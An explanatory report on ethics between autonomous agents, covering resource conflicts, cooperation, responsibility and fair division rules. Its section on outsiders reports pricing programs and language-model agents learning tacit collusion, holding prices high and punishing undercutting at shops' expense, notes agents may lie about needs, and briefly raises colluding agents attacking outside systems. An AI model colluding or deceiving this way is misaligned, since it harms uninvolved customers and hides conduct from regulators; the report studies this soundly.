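# Ethical reasoning between machines: settling resource conflicts and predicting other agents

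## What it means for machines to treat each other ethically

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines' own decisions ethically acceptable. Most work in the field deals with how machines treat people. This report covers a smaller part of the field, which deals with how machines treat each other, such as when delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, cars from different makers try to enter the same gap in traffic, or programs compete for computing time. These machines are agents, meaning they sense, decide and act without step-by-step human direction. Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and problems arise when agents have different principals. A resource conflict occurs when the agents' claims on a resource exceed the supply.

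Two small cases illustrate most of the difficulties. In the first, called the passage, two robots from different firms arrive at opposite ends of a stretch of corridor with room for only one. Each can go or wait. Each combination of choices gives each robot a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that robot or its principal. The table lists the first robot's payoff first.

| | Second robot goes | Second robot waits |
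|---|---|---|
| First robot goes | −10, −10 | 3, 2 |
| First robot waits | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Both robots do better when one goes and the other gives way than when both wait, and a crash is far worse for each of them than waiting. But each robot gets one point more by being the one that goes, and the payoffs provide no basis for choosing which one should.

In the second case, robots A, B and C share a charger that is free for 60 minutes. A needs 50 minutes, B needs 30 and C needs 20, for a total of 100, so at least 40 minutes of need will go unmet. Each minute of charge is worth 3 points to A, 1 to B and 2 to C until that robot's need is met, and nothing after that. A full charge would therefore bring A 150 points, B 30 and C 40. Unlike the corridor, the hour can be split, and the difficulty is deciding how. The example assumes that a point is worth the same whichever robot gets it, which B's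 owner might well dispute.

When machine A treats machine B ethically, A gives proper weight to the interests of B's principal and of outsiders, the people and systems that the arrangement affects though they are not party to it. If B is a delivery robot that needs to charge, a flat battery presumably does the robot no harm, but it does harm the robot's owner and perhaps a patient waiting for the delivery. Giving proper weight to these interests requires an ethical commitment, which is a rule or value that an agent follows even when it would gain by breaking it. A robot that waits at the passage only to avoid a dent is being prudent rather than ethical.

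### Where the idea came from

The phrase "machine ethics" goes back at least to 1987, when Mitchell Waldrop used it in *AI Magazine*. The research programme began in 2004, when Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop on agent organisations. They argued that machines were becoming autonomous enough that at least some needed an ethical dimension, and they described prototypes. Earlier writers had mostly asked how people ought to use machines, and a few had asked how people ought to treat them, but both questions left the ethical reasoning to humans. The new field's early definition covered how machines behave towards human users and other machines.

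In November 2004 the United States National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the same three people $110,631 for the project. In the award abstract, NSF's *SGER* (the letters stand for a class of small exploratory grants), the investigators suggested that an ethical dimension could give machines "a basis for resolving resource conflicts or predicting behavior of other machines". They made this suggestion in part of one sentence, hedged with a "might" and a "could", in a passage on the project's wider benefits, and they described no mechanism for it. They promised two prototypes in limited domains, one that would use an ethical dimension to its advantage and one that would learn how much competing duties weigh against each other.

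After that, the part of the definition about how machines treat each other received less emphasis. By 2007 the Andersons included other machines only with a "perhaps". *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the two founders, gives the main aim as ethical behaviour "when interacting with human beings" and doesn't mention other machines in that statement. The shift is understandable, because the public worries about machines that hurt people, and the Andersons recommended starting with medical ethics, where experts had begun to agree about actual cases. There is no comparable agreement about how robots should treat each other at a charging point, though the computer scientist Seng Loke has since proposed an ethic of machine cooperation.

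### Built-in ethics and stated principles

Almost any machine has some ethics in its design, if only because it was designed not to hurt people. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2007) distinguishes four kinds of agent. An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not; a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time would qualify. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that has to pay out the right sum or an aircraft's collision warning. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what to do in them, and resolve conflicts between its principles. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

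Moor thought designers should aim for explicit ethical agents, since full ones may never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal. He acknowledged that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

Suppose two robots meet in the corridor, and their only ethics is a reflex that stops them whenever something is within two metres. Both stop and stay there, scoring 0 points each. The reflex is a good safety feature, but it doesn't determine which robot goes first. An explicit agent might instead apply a principle such as "the more urgent errand goes first" to the facts in the corridor.

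The Andersons' 2007 case for explicit principles rests mainly on two advantages. The first is that an agent with principles can explain why an action was right or wrong by citing one, while an agent that merely produces correct behaviour cannot. They compared this to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it. This matters in practice when robots have different owners, because an owner whose robot had to wait will ask why, and can challenge the reasoning only if the decision was based on a principle.

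Their second argument is that a principle can carry over to unforeseen cases, while behaviour programmed situation by situation covers only the situations the designer listed. This is true, but a principle helps in a new case only if the agent can tell what sort of case it is. Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, give the example of the rule in the law of war that soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians. The rule is easy to state, but a machine can hardly apply it, because the difference depends on context that artificial perception handles badly. The rule "The more urgent errand goes first" has the same weakness, because the robot has to find out how urgent the other robot's errand is, and the obvious way to do that is to ask the other robot.

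Moor's paper also bears on prediction, the other capability promised in the NSF abstract. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what a complex system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, without tracing its circuits or code. An observer can work out what an explicit agent will do if the observer knows the agent's principles and how it understands the facts, and assumes that it aims to do right. The observer could in principle be another machine.

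It is less clear how well any of this fits systems that learn their behaviour from data. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson doubted that anyone could ever guarantee ethical behaviour from deep-learning systems, because they arise "in a black-box fashion" from data that nobody has vetted. Moor had suggested that the best evidence of a robot's ethical competence would be the quality of its justifications. That test now looks too easy, because a language model can produce a persuasive justification for nearly anything, and the justification alone does not prove that the principle it cites influenced the decision.

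### Which principles

Philosophers usually sort ethical theories into three families. Consequentialists judge an act by its results alone. Under duty-based theories, something other than results, such as a promise or a right, can make an act right or wrong. Virtue-based theories start with the character an agent should have and treat particular acts as secondary. At the charger, a consequentialist would count the points, someone with a duty-based view would ask whether one of the robots had a reservation, and a virtue theorist would ask what a considerate robot is like.

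The Andersons set virtue aside, on the ground that only a machine's actions matter. To show that ethics can be computed at all they used the simplest consequentialist theory, on which the right act is the one that yields the most pleasure net of displeasure. For each available action, the machine takes every person affected and multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2, say) by how long it lasts and how probable it is. Then it adds up the results:

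total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The action with the highest total is chosen. The Andersons thought a machine might do this better than a person, since it makes fewer arithmetic errors and need not favour itself or its friends. Its impartiality is less certain when its owner bought it to serve their own interests.

They did not think the sum was enough, because maximizing it can mean sacrificing one person for a larger total, and it ignores what people deserve for what they have already done. They preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, each of which is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. Such a theory needs a procedure for deciding between conflicting duties, which is why one of the NSF prototypes was to learn weights for them.

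Sometimes the weights will be nearly equal. Michael Anderson said in the interview that the machine can then pick either option when its time is up. That seems fine for a machine on its own, but it is dangerous at the passage. If both robots pick at random between going and waiting, they will both go one time in four.

### Whether a machine can be ethical at all

Many people will object that machines are not moral agents. In a 2005 paper for a symposium on machine ethics, Torrance set out a strong form of this objection, which holds that it makes no sense to credit artificial agents with inherent moral duties towards people or inherent rights against them unless the agents are organisms, and sentient as well as rational. He left it as a challenge to show that the objection is wrong. Between two robots, the objection would seem to apply to both, since neither could have duties towards the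 other or rights against it.

The Andersons replied that doing the right thing, and being able to justify it by an acceptable principle, is separate from being morally responsible for it, though the two usually go together in humans. Responsibility may well require intention and free will, which they conceded would be hard to establish in a machine, but acting rightly requires neither. Moor made a similar argument about chess programs, which have no consciousness or free will but still play good moves because they get adequate information about the board and process it well. He added that people need free will partly to overcome temptation, and he saw no reason to build temptation into a robot. When a robot does wrong, its makers can hold it causally responsible and repair it.

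This reply seems good enough for the passage and charger cases. The duties in those cases are owed to the principals and to outsiders, who are people and organisations, so nobody has to settle whether robot B has rights. Moor thought the most serious objection was that computers lacked common sense, and he expected ethical robots to do well enough only in a limited set of situations.

The reply does not settle who is responsible for the damage when two robots collide. In the 2004 grant abstract, the three investigators wrote that machines with more responsibility must also bear an equal measure of accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the Andersons' later position. If machines cannot be responsible, the responsibility has to stay with their designers and principals, and a collision between two robots involves at least two sets of these people. Responsibility can also affect the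 decision itself. Belloni and colleagues describe an autonomous car in its own lane when another car charges into it. If the autonomous car stays in its lane, the other car has caused the accident, but if it swerves into the next lane, it may cause another accident itself. A calculation of probable harm could rate the two options as equal, even though the owner's legal position would differ between them.

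### When to use an ethical rule

Before choosing a rule, a practitioner has to decide whether the agents need one, and often they do not. If one company owns both robots at the passage, it receives every payoff, and a central controller can send one robot through and hold the other back. The same is true of a charger that serves a single fleet. Both are scheduling problems, and asking the robots to reason about fairness would only add overhead and new ways to fail.

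When machines have separate owners, a central controller may still work if all the owners trust whoever runs it and will hand over the information it needs. If not, they can agree on a fixed protocol, such as letting the robot from the north go first or having the charger run an auction. A protocol suits what Belloni and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, call automation, where a machine follows a set sequence of steps, as a washing machine does. They contrast it with autonomy, the capacity to act on one's own goals, perceptions and knowledge without outside intervention. Where the designers can list the cases in advance and the agents can recognise them reliably, a protocol takes less work than ethical reasoning and is much easier to check. It still carries an ethical judgement, which the designers made when they wrote it.

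Explicit ethical rules are worth adding to a system when its agents have different owners and its designers can't foresee every case. Belloni and colleagues had in mind open, decentralised systems of this kind, where agents of different designs act for different people and share resources. One of their examples is a set of personal assistants that negotiate a meeting time. A user is busy at a certain hour and is willing to tell one colleague why, but not another. The assistant has a duty to protect its user's privacy and is also supposed to help the group find a time. No central scheduler can settle this by looking up who owns what, and a protocol that covered every such secret would be very long.

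Most real systems will need some of each, and combining them needs care. The cars in the same study follow the highway code but have to judge when an emergency justifies breaking it. Suppose the two firms at the passage have agreed that the robot from the north goes first. One day the robot from the south is carrying blood to an operating theatre, and it reasonably concludes that urgency overrides the agreement. The robot from the north has no information about the blood and follows the agreement, so both enter the passage and each loses 10.

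## What several agents add to the ethics of one

A group of agents can do badly even if each one reasons well about its own choices and none is selfish or makes a mistake. Regan (1980) showed this in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* with two agents, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or leave it alone. The numbers below measure the value of the whole world, so the agents have nothing to compete over.

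| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Neither agent can influence what the other does. Both follow act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better results in the circumstances. For Whiff, those circumstances include whatever Poof does. Suppose neither pushes, and the world is worth 6. If Whiff had pushed alone, it would have been worth 0, so Whiff did the right thing, and by the same reasoning so did Poof. Yet the result is 4 units worse than if both had pushed.

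If both push, both have also done right. Everyone can therefore satisfy act-utilitarianism in a good pattern of actions or in a worse one, so Regan called the theory "indeterminate". He argued that everyone always satisfies the theory in the best pattern, so universal right action is necessary for the best result but not sufficient. His objection differs from the old complaint that the theory is hard to apply, because Whiff and Poof apply it perfectly.

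Regan defined rightness by the facts, regardless of what the agents believe, but a real machine has to act on an estimate of what the other agent will do. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability p, pushing has an expected value of 10p and not pushing has 6(1 − p), so pushing is better only when p is above 0.375. If each agent puts the chance that the other will push at 30%, both will hold back, and each will see its pessimistic prediction confirmed.

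Whiff and Poof want exactly the same thing, so one message ("I'm pushing") would be enough to coordinate them, which is a good reason to give machines a way to communicate. Communication works less well at the passage, where each robot gains a point by being the one that goes and so may have a motive to mislead the other.

Regan's solution, co-operative utilitarianism, has two steps. An agent first identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside the group as given. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, they push. If Poof is a broken machine that never pushes, Whiff is a group of one and doesn't push either, which secures the 6.

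The first step is hard because whether Whiff should count as a cooperator seems to depend on whether Whiff has recognised Poof as one, which depends on whether Poof has recognised Whiff. An earlier critic had dismissed a similar proposal as circular or self-contradictory. Regan spent two difficult chapters and an appendix arguing that it was neither, but he admitted that he had relatively little to say about how to put the theory into practice. Hayward has since argued, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, that altruists who each follow their individual reasons often do worse than altruists who follow "team-reasons", which concern what the group should do together. Hayward thinks utilitarians need both kinds of reason.

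### The ethics of an agent and the ethics of a system

If right acts can add up to a poor result, somebody has to evaluate the whole system as well as each act. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, call the decisions of individual agents "ethics in the small". Ethics in the large concerns the system those agents belong to, which also includes their principals and the norms, or rules of conduct, that apply to them all. They give the example of Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, who steals bread to feed his sister's family. Both stealing and letting the family starve would be wrong, so Chopra and Singh blame the society that left him with only those options.

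They call a system ethical at a given time, with respect to a given set of values, if and only if its outcomes align with those values at that time. Good norms help, but they don't guarantee good outcomes. In their example, a maker of driverless cars monitors passengers' conversations to target advertisements. The maker may have violated no norm, but the result conflicts with the passengers' privacy, so the sensible response is to change the norms.

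*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) describes a crossroads where cars on one road must stop for cars on the other. When traffic is heavy on the road with the right of way, a car on the other road may wait for an arbitrarily long time even though every car obeys the rule. In the paper's design, the car with the right of way compares the costs the two cars have built up so far, and learns to give way if the gap is large enough. This only works if each car knows the other's costs.

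Chopra and Singh's definition leaves open whose values should count. The values may belong to the system itself or to another system, so two systems can each meet their own ethical standards while violating the other's. A gang that divides its loot in a way its members think fair would be ethical by the gang's values. The definition is therefore useful for locating a fault, but not for resolving disagreements about whether there is one.

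*New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "posture" to make a similar distinction. An agent's individual posture is how it responds to the values of the people its actions affect. A systemic posture is how a system's designers weigh the values of all its stakeholders, for instance by maximizing total welfare or by keeping disparities small. The principals who use the system may hold a different posture from the one its designers built in. Murukannaiah and colleagues want each agent to consider the postures of its own user, the other principals it affects, and the system. They also point out that an agent can go wrong by misapplying an ethical instruction or by correctly carrying out an unethical one, so the system needs controls of its own. Their paper is a research agenda and leaves open how an agent should combine these three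 postures when they conflict.

### Why an agent can't assume that others share its ethics

Suppose robot A follows the rule that charger time should go where it earns the most points, and claims its full 50 minutes. Robots B and C follow a rule of equal shares and claim 20 minutes each. Together they have claimed 90 minutes of an hour, though each claim is correct under the rule its owner chose. If all three had followed A's rule, the claims would have been 50, 0 and 10 minutes; under equal shares, they would have been 20 minutes each. Either rule would have settled the conflict if everyone had used it, because both sets of claims add up to 60 minutes.

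Robots with different owners are likely to differ in this way, partly because designers have no agreed theory to build in. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveys the field and finds no consensus on which ethical theory suits any particular domain or which technique best implements a given theory. It treats the choice of norm when two agents disagree as an open question, and cites earlier work showing how hard it is to get autonomous agents to agree on even one norm.

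Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, argue that even an agent guaranteed to take moral values into account would have to work with others that hold different ethical preferences or ignore ethics altogether. Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, model self-driving cars from different organisations. The cars may have opposing goals and may lie when it benefits them. If C falsely reported that it needed 40 minutes, A and B could not detect the lie from the message alone.

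An agent therefore needs some view of the others before it can tell what its own principles require. If Whiff pushes because cooperation is right and Poof isn't a cooperator, the outcome is worth 0 instead of 6. An agent that cooperates with everybody is also easy to exploit. Agents can judge others by their own principles or bargain with them, but they first have to notice that the principles differ.

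### Who is responsible when several agents act

When a group causes harm, the harm would often have happened even if any one member had acted differently. Suppose a depot's circuit breaker trips when six or more robots charge at once, and eleven plug in. If any one of them had stayed unplugged, the other ten would still have tripped the breaker. If an agent causes a harm only when a different choice by that agent would have prevented it, then none of the eleven robots caused the power cut.

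Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that deals with this. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on one agent's act. If the smallest such number is N, the agent's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1).

An agent that is not a cause has a degree of 0. The main example is an election. When a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter has responsibility 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6. The same calculation applies to the robots at the depot. With six plugged in, each robot is fully responsible for the power cut, and with eleven, each has responsibility 1/6.

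The total of these responsibility values varies from case to case. It is 6 in the 6–5 election and 11/6 in the 11–0 election. After a collision at the passage, each robot has a responsibility of 1, because either could have prevented the crash by waiting. An insurer that wants to divide the repair bill will need another rule to do so.

The result also depends on how an investigator models the case. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses voters who control different numbers of votes. One voter might have 1,000 votes and another a single vote, with both backing the winner. If the first voter has to cast all 1,000 together, the second isn't a cause of the victory and has no responsibility for it. If the first voter may split them, a 500–500 split would make the single vote decisive, and the second voter's responsibility becomes 1/2. Similarly, a lone robot's responsibility alongside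 a large fleet could depend on whether the investigator treats the fleet as making one decision or many.

Responsibility in this sense assumes full knowledge of the facts. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is roughly the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given its information before it acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After they fire, the one with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

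The two robots from different firms had agreed that the northern one would go first. If the northern robot enters believing there is a 1% chance that the other will break the agreement, its blame for the crash is 0.01. If the southern robot enters believing there is an even chance that the other will give way, its blame is 0.5. These figures seem much closer to an ordinary observer's judgement than a score of 1 each. But measuring blame by a robot's beliefs also gives a firm a reason to build one that knows as little as possible. Chockler and Halpern recognise this problem and say that the right question may be what the agent should have known. By design, neither measure accounts for an agent's intentions or the alternatives it had, though both matter to a moral judgement.

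An agent deciding whether to join a shared project should look at the difference its act would make, rather than its share of the credit. Regan has two cases that show why. In both, 100 agents can take part in a project that needs at least 60 of them, and any agent that stays out can produce 1 unit of value alone. In the first case, the project is worth 110 units and 99 agents are already in. The last agent counts a hundredth of the benefit, or 1.1 units, as its own, so it joins. The project didn't need it, and the 1 unit it could have produced alone is lost. In the second case, the project is worth 50 units and 59 agents have committed. The sixtieth would get credit for only 50/60, or about 0.83 units, so it stays out to produce 1 unit alone, and the project's 50 units are lost.

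Someone also has to answer for what happened, and Chopra and Singh distinguish this accountability from blame. They describe a lender whose algorithm rejects worthy black applicants, though the lender broke no rule and could not have foreseen the result. A regulator can still call the lender to account, find it blameless and change the rules. They object to treating accountability as a penalty in the agent's payoffs, since the norm then becomes "do this, or pay". An agent that gains more from breaking the norm than it loses to the penalty would regard the matter as closed.

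Good records help, but they aren't enough. Frasheri and colleagues discuss an older proposal for every agent to sign its requests digitally, so that it can't later deny having made them. This requires some extra storage and processing, and it reduces privacy somewhat. Chopra and Singh point out that an agent can get around even perfect records by having another agent act on its behalf.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

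Cooperation has been the goal so far, but agents can also cooperate at the expense of people who have no say in the arrangement. Suppose two firms deliver parcels for the same group of shops, and each firm's software sets a price every week. Each delivery costs a firm 4. Under competition the price is 5, the shops buy 100 deliveries in total, and each firm makes a profit of 50. If both firms charge 8, the shops buy 80 deliveries and each firm makes 160. The firms gain 220 between them, while the shops pay 240 more for the deliveries they still buy and go without the other 20.

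The high price is unstable in the short run. A firm that charged slightly less than 8 would win all 80 deliveries and earn almost 320 that week. The sellers are in a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by taking more, yet all of them lose if all do so. Now suppose that if one firm undercuts, the other drops its price to 5 for good, leaving both with 50 a week. Let δ be the value a firm puts on next week's profit as a fraction of this week's. Keeping to the high price pays if

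160/(1 − δ) ≥ 320 + 50δ/(1 − δ),

which means δ has to be at least 16/27, or about 0.59. Patience and a readiness to respond to cheating are usually good qualities in a cooperative agent. Here they are what keeps the shops' bills high.

Software can learn this behaviour without anyone intending it. In a well-known 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues had pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. Schildknecht rewrote the original code in another programming language and got the same result (*Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, 2026). The programs reached profit gains of 70–90%, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. If 8 is the monopoly price in the delivery example, the two firms would together earn between 254 and 298 a week, compared with 100 under competition. The programs also learned to punish a price cut with a price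 war, then return to the high price.

Language models behave in a similar way. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices in repeated markets, and the models reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Innocuous-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose, so a regulator could read the instructions and find nothing wrong with them. Fish and colleagues found similar results in auctions. Neves and Bussmann, in an article announced by Stanford Computational Antitrust, ran simulations with two sellers in which language-model agents also held prices above competitive levels without being told to.

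Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it concerns pricing software in general. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on collusion between different language models, cites a study of German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software merely helped each station set better prices, we would expect some effect from a single adopter, so the pattern fits collusion better.

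It is less clear how far the simulations apply to real markets. Most of the research concerns markets with two sellers, and both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. Real firms also use different models, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines these differences and finds that unequal patience undermines collusion, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting. In the delivery example, a firm with a δ of 0.4 would cut its price at once, and its more patient rival could not sustain the collusion. Differences between agents caused the problem at the charger, but here they protect the shops from collusion. The shops could lose that protection if the firms all bought the same software.

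Whether the pricing agents are behaving ethically depends on whose interests count. Murukannaiah and colleagues distinguish principals, who can act in a system, from other stakeholders, who only have an interest in it. In a hospital transfer, the doctor and nurse are principals, and the patient generally isn't. The shops can refuse to buy, but they don't help set the price. A pricing agent that counted only the two firms would rate the high price as good cooperation. If it gave the shops' losses the same weight as its owner's profits, it would calculate a gain of 220 and a loss of more than 240, and it would compete.

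Agents that can work together to keep a price high could also work together to attack an outside company's computers.

### Whether groups of language models judge differently

Testing an agent's moral judgement before it joins a group may not show how it will judge once it is there. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues gave six language models a set of standard moral dilemmas. Each model answered alone and also after discussion in groups of two or three. In dilemmas where someone has to harm one person directly to help more people, all six models found the harm more acceptable in a group than alone.

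Groups of people shift in the same direction when they discuss such cases, but apparently for a different reason. People in groups become more sensitive to outcomes, while the models became either less sensitive to the norm against harm or more impartial between strangers and people close to them. The kind of change matters to anyone designing a group of agents, because a more impartial group might treat outsiders better, while one less sensitive to norms could treat them worse.

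These were answers to written dilemmas, and it is uncertain how well they predict conduct. Murukannaiah and colleagues cite research in which people's answers to hypothetical moral questions failed to predict their real-life behavior, and there is little reason to trust language models' answers more. Still, testing agents only one at a time doesn't show a designer how they will judge together, so it would be better to test the group as well.

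## Dividing a scarce resource by a rule of fairness

Robots A, B and C need 50, 30 and 20 minutes on the charger, which is available for one hour. Each minute of charge earns them 3, 1 and 2 points. Suppose for now that everyone reports these figures honestly and that all three owners accept the same rule. Four simple rules would each divide the hour differently.

| Rule | Minutes for A, B, C | Points for A, B, C | Total points |
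|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 50, 0, 10 | 150, 0, 20 | 170 |
| Equal split | 20, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 40 | 120 |
| Proportional to need | 30, 18, 12 | 90, 18, 24 | 132 |
| Maximin | 12, 30, 18 | 36, 30, 36 | 102 |

To get the most points in total, the charger serves the robots in order of points per minute. A gets all the time it needs, C gets the remaining 10 minutes, and B gets none. The robots need 100 minutes in total but only 60 are available, so the proportional rule gives each robot 60% of what it needs.

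Under maximin, the worst-off party should do as well as possible. B has the fewest points under each of the other rules, and even a full charge brings it only 30 points, so it gets its full 30 minutes. A then needs 10 minutes to reach 30 points and C needs 15, which leaves 5 minutes. More charge can't help B, so the spare minutes go to the next worst-off. A gets 2 and C gets 3, and both end with 36 points.

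A's owner does best under the greatest total, B's under maximin and C's under the equal split, so the owners may fight over which rule to use.

### What speaks for each rule

The greatest-total rule produces the most points from the hour. If the owners can pay each other, it could leave all of them better off than an equal split. A would gain 90 points from the switch while B and C would lose 20 each, so A's owner could pay each of the other two 30 and still be 30 ahead. Without such payments, B's owner has little reason to join a scheme under which its robot never charges. The rule also depends on a point being worth the same to every owner.

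Splitting the charging time equally requires no information about anyone's errands, and any owner can check the split with a clock. But it doesn't meet everyone's needs equally, because C gets all the charge it needs and A gets 40% of what it needs.

The equal split also has a less obvious argument behind it. It is the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximizes the product of what each party gains compared with having no agreement. If the robots get a, b and c minutes, and all of them get nothing when talks fail, the product is

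3a × b × 2c = 6abc.

With 60 minutes to share, this product is largest when each gets 20 minutes. Multiplying B's points by four would multiply every possible product by four, so the best division would stay the same. Finding it therefore doesn't require comparing A's points with B's.

In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) argue for Nash welfare, the product of people's gains. Their case centres on a result from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. Suppose we can measure how much better one outcome is than another for the same person, but can't compare these amounts between people. Suppose we also prefer any division that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and rank two divisions only by what people get under those two. Given a fallback that is the worst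 case for everybody, Nash welfare is the only measure that meets these conditions.

The fallback strongly affects the division, though. Suppose A could earn 45 points at another charger if the talks failed, while B and C would still get nothing. The product becomes (3a − 45) × b × 2c, and the best division is 30 minutes for A and 15 each for B and C. A gets half the hour because it needs the agreement less. This is a realistic account of bargaining, but it is strange to call the result fair.

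Dividing charging time in proportion to need leaves each robot short by the same fraction, which seems right when the needs are real and nobody is to blame for them. But it also rewards owners for buying robots with bigger batteries, and it assumes that 60% of a charge is 60% as useful as all of it. A robot that needs all 30 minutes to finish its round may gain nothing from 18 minutes.

Maximin protects whoever would otherwise lose most, which may reassure an owner who can't tell in advance whose robot that will be. Here it raises B from 0 to 30 points by giving it half the hour, but B does the least with that time, so the total falls 68 points below the maximum. The worst-off robot at a charger also needn't have the worst-off principal, so B may belong to the richest of the three firms.

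### Combining several grounds of claim

In *Distributive Justice* (1966), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed seven grounds on which people claim a share: equality, need, ability or achievement, effort, productive contribution, usefulness to society, and supply and demand. He thought that each can support a legitimate claim but none is enough on its own, and that justice requires identifying which claims are present in a given case and reconciling them when they conflict.

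Jeremy Pitt, Dídac Busquets and Sam Macbeth turned this into a procedure for software agents that draw on a common stock, in *Distributive Justice for Self-Organised Common-Pool Resource Management* (2014). The procedure ranks the agents on each ground of claim and gives more points for a higher place. It multiplies the points by the weight of that ground, adds up each agent's weighted points, and serves the agents in order of their totals until the stock runs out. The agents then vote on the grounds of claim, and their votes adjust the weights for the next round.

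Suppose the charger uses three equally weighted rankings, each giving a robot 3, 2 or 1 points for first, second or third place. A needs charge the most, followed by B and then C. B has had the least charging time so far, followed by C and then A, with only a few minutes between them. C's owner has contributed the most to the charger's upkeep, followed by B's and then A's. The totals are 5 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so B charges for 30 minutes, C for 20 and A for the last 10.

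By the next day, A has received the least charge and B the most, while the other two rankings haven't changed. A now has 7 points, C has 6 and B has 5, so A charges for 50 minutes, C for 10 and B not at all. Over the two days, A gets 60 minutes and B and C get 30 each. Each robot therefore gets between half and three-quarters of what it needed, although the split looks lopsided on either day alone.

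Pitt and colleagues similarly found in simulations that allocations that were quite unequal in any one round added up to a much fairer distribution over many. Voting lets the agents change the rule without a central authority, but it gives each agent a reason to vote for whichever ground ranks it first. A firm with most of the robots could presumably outvote the others.

### Agents that learn to help the worst-off

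Designers can also let agents learn how to share, and build a fairness principle into the rewards from which they learn. The cars that Mashayekhi and colleagues designed, which come to give way to a car with much higher costs than their own, work like this. When the other car's costs exceed its own by more than a threshold c, a car that goes first subtracts a penalty from the value it attaches to going first:

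penalty = β × (other car's costs − own costs − c).

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the car reacts to inequality. Each time the car goes first while the gap is too wide, the value of going first falls further, until the car learns to wait. Mashayekhi and colleagues compare the penalty to guilt, but only as a metaphor.

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) applied maximin more directly, in agents they call RAWL-E after the philosopher John Rawls. Four agents gather berries on a small grid and can eat them to stay healthy or throw them to each other. In one version of the simulation, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. In another, short agents can reach only the berries on the ground, and tall agents can reach only the berries in the trees.

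The agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. A RAWL-E agent gets an extra 0.4 when it improves the position of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. Throwing a berry to any other agent earns 0.5. For a well-fed RAWL-E agent, throwing a berry to the worst-off one therefore brings 0.9, while eating it brings at most 0.8. Agents in the comparison group get 0.5 for throwing and 1.0 for eating. Woodgate and colleagues lowered some of the RAWL-E agents' other rewards so that the extra ones wouldn't give them an automatic advantage.

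The researchers counted a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents had adopted it. More norms of sharing emerged among the RAWL-E agents, such as throwing a berry when a neighbour is doing badly and the thrower is healthy with berries to spare. The table gives average results for the version with separate plots, over 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps each. Well-being combines an agent's health with the berries it is carrying, and the Gini index measures inequality from 0 (none) to 1.

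| | Ordinary agents | RAWL-E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten by the worst-off agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The improvement in the worst-off agent's well-being was large. The difference in berries eaten was not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was negligible. The same pattern held in the version with short and tall agents, but the differences were smaller.

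Total well-being rose with the berries, probably because a berry adds the same amount of health whoever eats it, so helping the worst-off agent lowers the group's total very little. At the charger, where maximin gives the lowest total of the four rules, each minute moved from A to B lowers the group's total by 2 points. The berry results are therefore weak evidence about cases where the worst-off agent also benefits least from the resource.

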